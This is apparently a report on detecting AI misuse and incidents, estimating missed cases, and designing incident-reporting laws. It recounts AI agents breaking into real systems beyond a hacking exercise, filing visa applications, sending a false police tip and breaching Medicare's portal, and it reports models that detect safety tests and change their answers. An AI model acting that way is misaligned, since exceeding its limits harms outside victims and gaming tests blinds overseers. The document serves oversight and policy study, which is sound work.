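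Analysing an account's behaviour over time can reveal misuse that single requests do not. A request to look for weaknesses in a company's website could come from the company's own security staff, but this is much less likely if the same account makes such requests about many unrelated companies. One criminal whom Anthropic tracked attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. This method is slower than a classifier because a pattern takes time to emerge, so a three-hour theft may be over before the account looks unusual.

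It also works poorly when one person uses many accounts or someone else's account. A single operator in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 false political headlines. A French-speaking activist ran a hacking campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, so the activity appeared under the names of legitimate customers. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Analysts therefore need to look for habits that several accounts share. The software used by the operator in Bangladesh always requested 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic expected the operator to return, so it built detectors for the operation's habits.

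Investigators who already know an offender can search for the same servers, tools and routines elsewhere, so one lead can expose a large operation. Anthropic's investigators linked about 70 seemingly independent news websites to one account and a French advertising agency, partly because the sites shared hosting. Investigators may recognise a returning offender quickly, but mapping a new network can take weeks, and they may never find someone with no link to a known case.

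They also see only what offenders do on their own company's service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that came back and used ChatGPT to write instructions apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such activity seldom stays on one platform. Each company may therefore see only a harmless-looking part of it.

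Random sampling is the only one of the six methods that doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what a case looks like. Staff read a random selection of requests and count the harmful ones. This works well for common harms such as spam, but poorly for rare ones. If one request in a million is harmful, a sample of 10,000 requests has a 1% chance of containing any harmful ones, and staff would have to read about 3 million to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

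A sample with no harmful requests also doesn't rule out many missed cases. If staff read n requests and find no harm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n. For example, if they find no harm in 30,000 requests that a classifier passed, the rate could still be 1 in 10,000, or 100,000 missed requests per billion passed.

Stored logs let a team search for activity that nobody knew to look for at the time. They don't help if the operator never recorded the activity or has deleted the record, and the search may come months after the harm. Rein (2026) notes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that agents in recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and in their written reasoning.

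Automated monitors can check the same kind of record within minutes. One OpenAI monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes of it contacting an outside chatbot, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. But the run was not stopped until about two and a half hours after that. Better detection would have saved little time, because nearly all of the delay came after the review began.

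Finally, outsiders such as victims, researchers, other companies and independent testers can report what they see. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says this happened in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the cyber safeguards were off.

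Outsiders can find harms that leave no obvious sign in a company's own data, but they miss harms that have no visible victim or that nobody connects to AI. Their reports may also take months to arrive. A developer that has published a model's weights must still rely mostly on these reports, because it cannot see what people do with copies on their own computers. Companies that host copies can monitor their own customers, but they need not tell the developer what they find unless a law or contract requires it.

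### What company misuse reports show

Anthropic explains how it found six of the influence operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its investigations led to three and its internal detection systems to two. The sixth was found through a tip from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, which track Russian influence networks. That operation used Claude to prepare pro-Russian material for daily broadcast on a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic rated its reach at 4 on a six-point scale, above the 2 or 3 it gave four of the others. Internal detection had therefore missed, or at least not found first, one of the operations with the widest reach.

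Some operations ran for a long time before Anthropic disrupted them. The 70 fake news websites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025. Anthropic's report covers disruptions from December onwards, so the network must have run for at least eleven weeks. Anthropic describes this as an early disruption because the sites had not yet built a real audience, although they had published at least 8,913 articles.

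Another case shows why audience size is not always the right test of whether detection came in time. A former editor at the Moldovan branch of Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet, used Claude to help spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the election of 28 September 2025. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's ban on the account must have come at least two months after the vote. That was too late to affect the election, though the ban could still prevent later propaganda.

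Durations like these probably make detection look faster than it is, because they leave out operations that no one has found yet, including any that have run for years. The reports also omit most of the cases that the companies found. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases instead of typical ones.

OpenAI's reports have the same limitation. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), four of the eight case studies concern covert influence operations, and none is mainly about breaking into computers. This does not show that people rarely use ChatGPT for hacking, because the mix of cases depends on what OpenAI investigated and chose to publish.

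A company also cannot follow many operations once they leave its service. Anthropic can see someone plan a campaign and write its articles, often before a social media company could see any of it, but it needs public sources and other companies' data to learn what happened next. In the Russian state media cases, it could not determine what share of the outlets' output had involved Claude.

None of this shows how many cases the companies missed. If a company reports 50 operations, it may have found 50 out of 60 or 50 out of 5,000. Finding out requires an estimate of the detectors' sensitivity, which more published case studies would not provide.

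### The log reviews of 2026

Anthropic's search of its own logs shows how much the result can depend on where a company looks. On 30 July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found them by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did and wrote.

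That search left out a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August, while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Even a detector with perfect sensitivity would have missed it, because the search did not cover that transcript.

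Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that remained. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is about one incident per 120 million transcripts searched, or one per 2.3 million that Claude reviewed.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The models may well share this second defect, so the wide search was worthwhile.

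*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two more cases, which Anthropic disclosed in October. In one, a model that could not load a practice form found the real one on a US State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. In the other, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October.

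These cases show why "no other cases of similar severity" should not be read as "no other cases". They do not prove that the search of 481 million transcripts failed, because they may have been outside that set, or Anthropic may have judged them less severe than the break-ins.

OpenAI's count also rose as the company searched old logs in the months after the Hugging Face intrusion. Forlini reports that it disclosed four more incidents in mid-October, bringing its published total to 19, most of them from May or June. Google and Meta found similar cases when they looked. Google found that Gemini had hacked three companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Rein cites.

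A company's incident count can rise just because the company is searching better. Smallpox counts in West Africa rose this way when teams began looking for cases instead of waiting to hear of them. Suppose a company's agents cause 20 incidents every month. If its searches find 20% of them in one month and 60% in the next, the count triples from 4 to 12 although the agents have not changed. The count would be lowest if the company stopped searching.

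If a company finds three times as many cases after improving its search, it can run the new search on an old month's logs to check whether behaviour has got worse. If the new search also finds three times as many cases in those logs as the old search did, the better search explains the whole rise. The company should also record both when each incident happened and when staff found it, so that a batch of old cases doesn't look like a sudden outbreak.

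Recent months can look better than they were because people have had less time to search them. Most of OpenAI's published cases date from May or June. Its agents may have behaved better from July onwards because OpenAI fixed something, or OpenAI may have searched the earlier logs more thoroughly.

### Estimate how many cases were missed

A team can measure a detector's sensitivity by planting test cases and counting how many it catches. If the team plants 200 and the detector catches 160, the sensitivity is about 80%, with a plausible range from 74% to 85%. If the same detector has found 40 real cases, the best estimate of the real total is 50. A small test can reveal a bad detector, but showing that a detector is very good takes a larger one. A detector that catches all 60 planted cases could still have a sensitivity as low as 95%.

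The staff who review alerts should not know which cases are tests, because they may take more care over those cases if they do. The team can then time the whole process, including how long it takes for someone to look at an alert. It needs to keep the tests from harming anyone and remove them from its incident figures afterwards.

The main weakness of planted cases is that someone has to think of them. If the same people design the detector and the tests, they will tend to overlook the same cases in both, so the measured sensitivity will be too high. Cases reported by outsiders make better tests because they include some that the detector originally missed.

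Another approach compares two detectors on real cases. Suppose the first finds 60 cases, the second finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The first detector found 30 of the second's 50 cases, so its sensitivity appears to be 60%. If its 60 cases are 60% of the total, there are 100 cases altogether. In general:

Estimated total = (cases found by the first × cases found by the second) / cases found by both

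Together the detectors found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different cases, so they missed about 20. Ecologists use the same method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. With numbers this small, the total could plausibly be from about 84 to 115, so the detectors could have missed from about 4 to 35 cases.

The method assumes that the two detectors catch cases independently. If both have the same blind spot, the estimate will be too low. Suppose there are really 200 cases, of which half are obvious and half are well hidden. Each detector catches 80% of the obvious cases and 10% of the hidden ones, and within each group they make their mistakes independently. The results are:

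| | Obvious cases | Hidden cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real total | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Found by each detector | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Found by both | 64 | 1 | 65 |
| Found by at least one | 96 | 19 | 115 |

The formula gives a total of about 125 when applied to the figures for all cases. The team would believe it had missed about 10 cases when it had missed 85. The two lists agree well because both consist mostly of obvious cases, so close agreement between detectors is not good evidence that either is thorough.

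Applying the formula to each group separately gives the correct answer here of 100 cases in each. In practice, a team may not know which cases belong together, and an estimate that depends on a single overlapping hidden case is little better than a guess. Choosing detectors that rely on different evidence, such as victim reports and a classifier that reads requests, is more useful. The estimate can also be too high if the detectors specialise in different cases. If one looks mainly for fraud and the other mainly for hacking, few cases will appear on both lists, even if the detectors missed very few between them.

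The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's log review. The earlier searches had found four incidents, and the wide search found the same four, so the formula gives an estimate of zero missed incidents. But a search that caught only half of all incidents would still have had a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four. The earlier and wide searches also all used AI to read transcripts, so they may have missed the same incidents. Staff knew about the four incidents before the wide search and may have designed it with them in mind. The result is mildly reassuring about break-ins over the internet, but it is almost no evidence about misbehaviour that left no sign of internet access, because the first stage would have discarded it.

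### Models that suspect a test

Developers also test models for misbehaviour before release, but these tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in ordinary use. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that detects a test may give the answers it predicts the testers want.

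AISI found signs of this in its own testing. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The figure does not measure how often the model behaved differently as a result.

How much a developer can learn from testing could depend heavily on whether the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 tests. If suspecting a test doesn't change its behavior, the developer can be fairly confident that it misbehaves in less than about 0.3% of similar tasks. But if it always behaves well when it suspects a test, and it suspects one 96% of the time, only the 40 tests it didn't suspect are informative. The true rate in ordinary use could then be as high as about 7%.

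Test awareness affects tests of a model more than tests of its monitor. A team can test a monitor by giving it records of past misbehaviour, without convincing any model that a situation is real. The team can also watch models in real use, where there is no test to detect. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and uses separate AI agents to look for misbehaviour.

But monitoring is also getting harder. AI models now commonly review other models' actions, written reasoning, or both. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind AISI's findings, reports that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers do not yet understand their limits well. Operators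 should therefore remeasure a monitor's sensitivity for each new model, because the figure from an earlier model may be too high.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judged that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that their developers did not intend. One limitation it listed was that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

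Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of the claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

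Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not test the monitors themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments.

The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but their reasons matter more here. If the risk is low because the model's capabilities are limited, a more capable model could be dangerous even if Anthropic's monitoring stayed as good as it was. Anthropic would then depend on detectors that its reviewers did not trust to reveal the increased risk.

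## Set up incident reporting and turn reports into rates

Even a company with good detectors sees only what happens on its own systems, and it can keep what it finds to itself. Incident reporting lets regulators and other companies learn of cases they would otherwise miss. Designers of a reporting system must decide who has to report, which incidents count, and how soon and to whom they must be reported. They must also decide how far to protect the people who report, and who may learn from the reports. Even a good system yields only a count of incidents, which can rise while the rate of harm falls.

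### What aviation and medicine learn from reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, then invited crews to report such mistakes. Many were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over collecting the reports.

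The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is voluntary and confidential. NASA removes names from the reports, publishes many of them in a searchable database and sends alerts about urgent hazards. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoids a fine or suspension, unless there was an accident or a crime. The system receives about 100,000 reports a year, mostly about events in which nobody was hurt.

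These reports are useful for learning how things go wrong but not for estimating how often, because a pilot who fears a penalty has more reason to file than one whose mistake nobody saw. In the early 2000s NASA also surveyed thousands of pilots by telephone. The Associated Press reported in 2007 that these pilots described at least twice as many bird strikes, near collisions and runway intrusions as other government systems had recorded. NASA doubted the survey's reliability, but if the survey was accurate, those systems were missing at least half of these events.

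US drug manufacturers must report serious, unexpected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration within 15 days. But they can report only the ones they hear about, and doctors and patients usually have no duty to tell anyone. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of under-reporting in 2006 and found that 94% of side effects went unreported in the median study, with a range of 82% to 98% in the middle half of the studies. If 6% of side effects are reported, 60 reports represent about 1,000 cases. Using the 82% to 98% range, they could represent anywhere from about 330 to 3,000.

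Regulators can still discover new side effects from such incomplete data by comparing shares. Suppose 10% of the reports about one drug mention liver failure, compared with 1% of the reports about all other drugs. That difference is a reason to investigate even if nobody knows how many patients took the drug, as long as people are about equally likely to report liver failure whichever drug they took. An AI regulator could likewise compare models, for example by the share of reports that involve unauthorised access. News coverage of unauthorised access by one model would distort the comparison, because people would start looking for more cases involving that model.

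AI regulators probably need both voluntary and mandatory reporting. A confidential voluntary channel suits near-misses, because people can easily keep quiet about them and there is seldom a victim who deserves an explanation. Companies should be required to report serious incidents, because that is when they have the most to lose by coming forward.

### The AI reporting laws

Three US states have passed laws requiring developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents". California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July, takes effect the same day, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The EU's AI Act imposes two reporting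 duties, one for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" and one for AI systems in "high-risk" uses such as hiring or medical devices.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority |
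| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
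| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 if someone has died, or 2 for the most disruptive incidents | National authorities |

The state laws define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72-hour reporting period begins once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a developer cannot delay the deadline by putting off a final conclusion. Fines for failing to report are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but they apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A first fine would therefore be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

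The initial report can be brief. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short, plain description. California also requires the date and nature of the incident, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Developers in both states may amend a report as they learn more.

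Few people will see these reports, because all three states exempt them from public records laws, though officials may pass them to other parts of government. (Counsel Stack reproduces California's exemption.) New York will publish anonymised, aggregated information each year from 2028 and Illinois from 2029, but a developer whose model has the same flaw as a competitor's may need the details within days. An annual summary could leave that developer in the same position as TWA's pilots, who lacked a warning that another airline already had. There are also so few large developers that officials may struggle to describe an incident usefully without revealing whose it was.

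Protection for employees who report is also limited. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who California's law protects. Illinois keeps employee reports confidential, but its definition of a "covered employee" includes only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers an incident may not be covered.

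### Why most of the 2026 incidents fell outside the laws

New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, and California's is essentially the same. It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Such a risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
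- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. California's government said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The false police tip and the visa applications that Anthropic disclosed in October would probably not have met it either. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no such breakout has clearly qualified. Of the four kinds of reportable incident, only deception requires neither injury nor enormous damage, but an agent can break into another company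 without deceiving its own developer. When a model does deceive its developer, the developer is the first to judge whether catastrophic risk has materially increased.

The definition has a particularly serious gap for stolen weights. A developer would not have to report a theft unless it led to death, injury, or catastrophic harm. By then the thieves may have made many copies, and the authorities would have lost their best chance of finding the first one.

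The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader but still focuses on harm that has already happened. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta think it arguably does not cover the Hugging Face intrusion. A leak of personal data might count as a breach of fundamental rights, but they note that most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data. European Commission guidance treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. OpenAI reported the intrusion to the AI Office anyway, and the office judged the disclosure insufficient.

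EU reports may also be hard to combine. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that reports under the two articles go to different authorities, and that nobody has to consolidate or publish them.

Some of the companies concerned now support wider rules. OpenAI said in August 2026 that California should amend SB 53 to expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Hoefer reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and that three federal agencies opened voluntary channels for reporting incidents and near-misses. Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts.

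Hoefer also describes how a candid report may reveal what failed, what engineers knew and when, which helps other companies prevent a repeat but also helps anyone who wants to sue. Wider rules would worsen this conflict. Aviation's compromise was to protect people who report honest mistakes, but not those involved in accidents or crimes. AI regulators could similarly promise not to use near-miss reports as grounds for a penalty, while still letting victims of actual incidents seek compensation.

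### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the government did not learn of it until September. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, then emailed a general public inbox. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation.

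These dates suggest that the breach went unnoticed for roughly two months and then unreported for another month. A legal deadline that starts at discovery could have removed only that last month. The false tip to the Philadelphia police also went undetected for over two months, and notification followed a week or two later. In both cases, better detection would have saved more time than a stricter deadline.

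The final month was still the easiest part of the delay to avoid. OpenAI could have told the Australian government what it knew and corrected the details later, as New York and Illinois will allow. The government could then have checked for itself whether the agent had left anything behind or reached other systems.

Even a prompt warning is useless if nobody with authority reads it. Ortega recommends that both companies and the government name contacts in advance, with a telephone line or monitored address that works around the clock. The victim also needs a warning, but the reporting sections of the New York and Illinois acts require developers to notify officials, not the organisation whose systems a model has entered.

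Other companies have also been slow to disclose incidents. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

### Faster notice and wider coverage

Ortega wants companies to tell a government agency about an incident immediately, or at most 24 hours after finding it. The company would send a short account of what happened, the effects and what it had done so far. US nuclear plants already have to report incidents within one to 24 hours, depending on severity, and laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if a genetically engineered organism escapes containment.

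In Ortega's proposal, the notice matters mainly because the agency could act on it. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, such as helping electricity companies restore power after an AI-assisted attack. It could later examine the model to find the cause, then order every relevant provider to fix the same weakness, so one company's report could lead to a uniform safeguard across the industry.

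The proposal has two important gaps. It counts an event as an incident only if the event weakens a claim in the company's safety argument, so a company can have fewer incidents to report by claiming less. Ortega recognises this and suggests that officials could review the arguments before release. The proposal also covers only publicly available models, so it would probably have missed the Hugging Face intrusion, which came mainly from an internal OpenAI model.

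A 24-hour deadline for every incident would also produce many reports that turn out to be trivial or wrong. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests deadlines ranging from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. Graduated deadlines seem a better use of an agency's staff, provided companies do not have to establish an incident's severity before they first report it.

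People also disagree about who should report. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York's threshold, which depends on the computing power used in training, suits AI agents poorly because a smaller model that can browse the web and control a computer may do more damage than a larger one that only answers questions. They would instead consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and what tools it has. They cite researchers at the University of Toronto who showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. No frontier developer would see such a worm, so Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to extend to the other companies that supply, host and use AI systems.

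Legislators have partly accepted this argument. SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Illinois encourages developers to report incidents involving models below its threshold but does not require them to.

If more companies had to report, thousands of small ones would have to learn the rules, and someone would have to read what they sent. Matias and Zhang also warn that the RAISE Act gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports easier to file. A reasonable compromise is to require reports of serious harm from everyone who operates an AI agent, while accepting near-misses from smaller operators on a short voluntary form. Otherwise, most incidents may go unreported, as happens in drug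 reporting, where manufacturers have a strict deadline but never learn of most cases.

### From counts to rates

The number of reports depends on how much people use AI, how often a use causes harm and how often someone reports that harm:

Reports = uses × harm per use × share of harm reported

Suppose reports triple in a year while use grows fivefold and the chance that someone reports a harmful event doubles. Harm per use has then changed by a factor of 3 / (5 × 2) = 0.3, a fall of 70%, although the tripling of reports alone would suggest a rise. A developer needs this rate to judge whether its model has become safer. Total harm, which matters to a hospital treating the victims, has still risen by half, because five times as much use at 0.3 times the rate gives 1.5 times the harm.

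The chance of reporting is usually the hardest of these figures to estimate, and the conclusion can depend on it. The table keeps the same tripling of reports and fivefold growth in use:

| Chance that someone reports a harmful event | Harm per use | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Halves | Rises 20% | 6 times as much |
| Does not change | Falls 40% | 3 times as much |
| Doubles | Falls 70% | 1.5 times as much |
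| Quadruples | Falls 85% | Falls 25% |

A regulator can estimate the chance that an incident is reported by surveying a sample of likely victims and checking how many of their cases appear in its files. It can also compare its files with an independent list of incidents, using the capture-recapture method. If it has neither estimate, it should publish the incident rates for several plausible reporting chances instead of a single rate.

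The rate also depends on how use is measured. Suppose a company's agents run twice as many sessions as last year and work five times as long in each, while incidents rise fivefold. The rate per session is then 2.5 times what it was, but the rate per hour of work has halved. For break-ins by agents, hours or actions are probably the better measure, since each action is another opportunity to cross a limit. Regulators could ask for these figures along with the incident reports, because outsiders can rarely estimate them.

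Small counts need particular care because they can double by chance. If 12 incidents occur over two years in which use, reporting and the true rate stay constant, eight or more will fall in the second year about 19% of the time. A rise from four incidents to eight may therefore not mean that the true rate has increased.

### What news-based databases can show

Most public data on AI incidents comes from news stories. The AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers to submit and edit entries, held 1,200 incidents by October 2025. The OECD runs a similar monitor. Both over-represent dramatic events covered in English and miss harms that are slow or private. People can also give their counts more weight than they deserve. Abraham and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database published an informal blog post about deepfake fraud, and a Guardian headline called it a "study" four days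 later.

Abraham and colleagues wanted to find out whether such data could still support decisions if researchers corrected it for exposure, reporting delays and media attention. Like health agencies facing an epidemic with patchy data, they tried to identify the phase that each type of incident had reached:

| Phase | Pattern |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened |
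| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic and show no sustained growth |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate has settled at a high level |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but safeguards have reduced their rate and severity |
| Rare, mitigated | Safeguards keep incidents infrequent and mild |

Self-driving cars offered a good test because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. The researchers compared these records with 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database between July 2014 and February 2025. On average, incidents took 170 days to appear in the database. The curve the researchers fitted to these delays implies that about 59% appear within 30 days, so ten incidents on record after 30 days would suggest an eventual total of about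 17.

The database performed badly. From 2019 onwards it never contained more than four incidents in a month, while the mandatory reports reached 22. The researchers assigned a phase to each month from each source, and the two agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Part of the mismatch was unavoidable because the database had no incidents in more than half of the months, while companies reported at least one collision in every month. But even when the database did contain incidents, its phases were of little use for inferring those in the mandatory records.

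The number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat, while the number per million miles appeared to fall. The researchers suggest that growth in driving offset an improvement in safety. However, the decline could be due to chance (p = 0.27, so a trend at least this strong would appear about 27% of the time if the true rate were constant).

Abraham and colleagues conclude that people who know an industry should decide the phase, using the statistics as one input. To show how, they read the database's reports on self-driving cars and identified when the driverless taxi operators Waymo and Cruise began or stopped driving in California. Their conclusion is plausible, but this exercise is only a weak test of it, because they had already analysed the mandatory records and no independent panel tried the same exercise.

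Their other case was deepfakes, which have no mandatory reporting, so they used 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. As a rough measure of exposure, they counted the stars, or bookmarks, that programmers gave eight popular deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. The adjusted risk jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. But stars measure interest in the tools, not the number of deepfakes made, so the researchers interpret the result as a pattern in reporting rather than a true rate of harm.

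The researchers also had to use judgement when choosing the label. The six-phase rules classified deepfakes as endemic and mitigated, but the researchers chose "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure reduced the underlying risk.

They recommend sending investigators to harms that are expanding rapidly or are endemic and unmitigated, while rare harms may need only passive monitoring. This makes sense for harms that do not spread, but if a harm can spread, waiting for rapid expansion misses the period when containment is easiest. For that reason, smallpox teams in West Africa concentrated on the months with the fewest cases. Similarly, a new technique for bypassing a model's safeguards may deserve investigators even when only three people are using it.

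In the endemic phase, investigators also need an identifiable target to act on. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber suspended its tests because regulators could identify the company responsible. No one can withdraw deepfake software that thousands of anonymous people have copied. Abraham and colleagues found a drop in adjusted risk after TikTok introduced a policy on deepfakes in 2020, but no clear benefit after later international declarations and laws. Other changes could explain the drop, but the pattern suggests focusing on the platforms that spread deepfakes instead of pursuing each creator.

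### Separate harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues use a simpler method. They estimate the total harm and the exposure in two periods, then classify the trend by whether exposure and harm per exposure are rising or falling:

| | Exposure falling | Exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Concentrating | Escalating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Receding | Mitigating |

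Mengesha and colleagues call a harm unclassifiable if the data is too poor to determine either trend. Escalating harms call for wider monitoring, urgent investigation of the causes and possibly regulation. They recommend targeted protection specifically for concentrating harms, because fewer people are exposed but those still exposed fare worse.

A blanket safeguard could itself produce this pattern. Suppose 10,000 accounts use a hacking tool and 100 of them cause harm. A new restriction drives away 9,000 accounts, including 50 of the harmful ones. The restriction has halved the number of harmful accounts but raised their share from 1% to 5%, so a check on a remaining account is five times as likely to find an offender.

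Their main example concerns conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked how often chatbots encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI had published an estimate that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, along with test results for several models. Mengesha and colleagues applied these figures to all major chatbots:

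| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a harmful response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | About 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Falls about 44% |

They classified the trend as mitigating, although harmful responses had risen by about 1.6 million. News-based records would have made the trend look worse. A search of the AI Incident Database found 2 matching entries in 2024 and 12 in 2025.

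The researchers rated their confidence as medium. After allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, they gave 58.6% weight to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating". Even these weights may overstate how sure the result is, because the researchers roughly guessed how uncertain the estimates were.

The apparent improvement also depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of bad responses in those tests. They took that share to be about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Dividing harm by exposure cancels the number of conversations and leaves an average of the same percentages. If other companies' chatbots improved less than ChatGPT, or the tests did not resemble ordinary conversations, the true rate may have fallen much less. The calculation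 is still useful because it shows which figure a regulator should ask other companies for.

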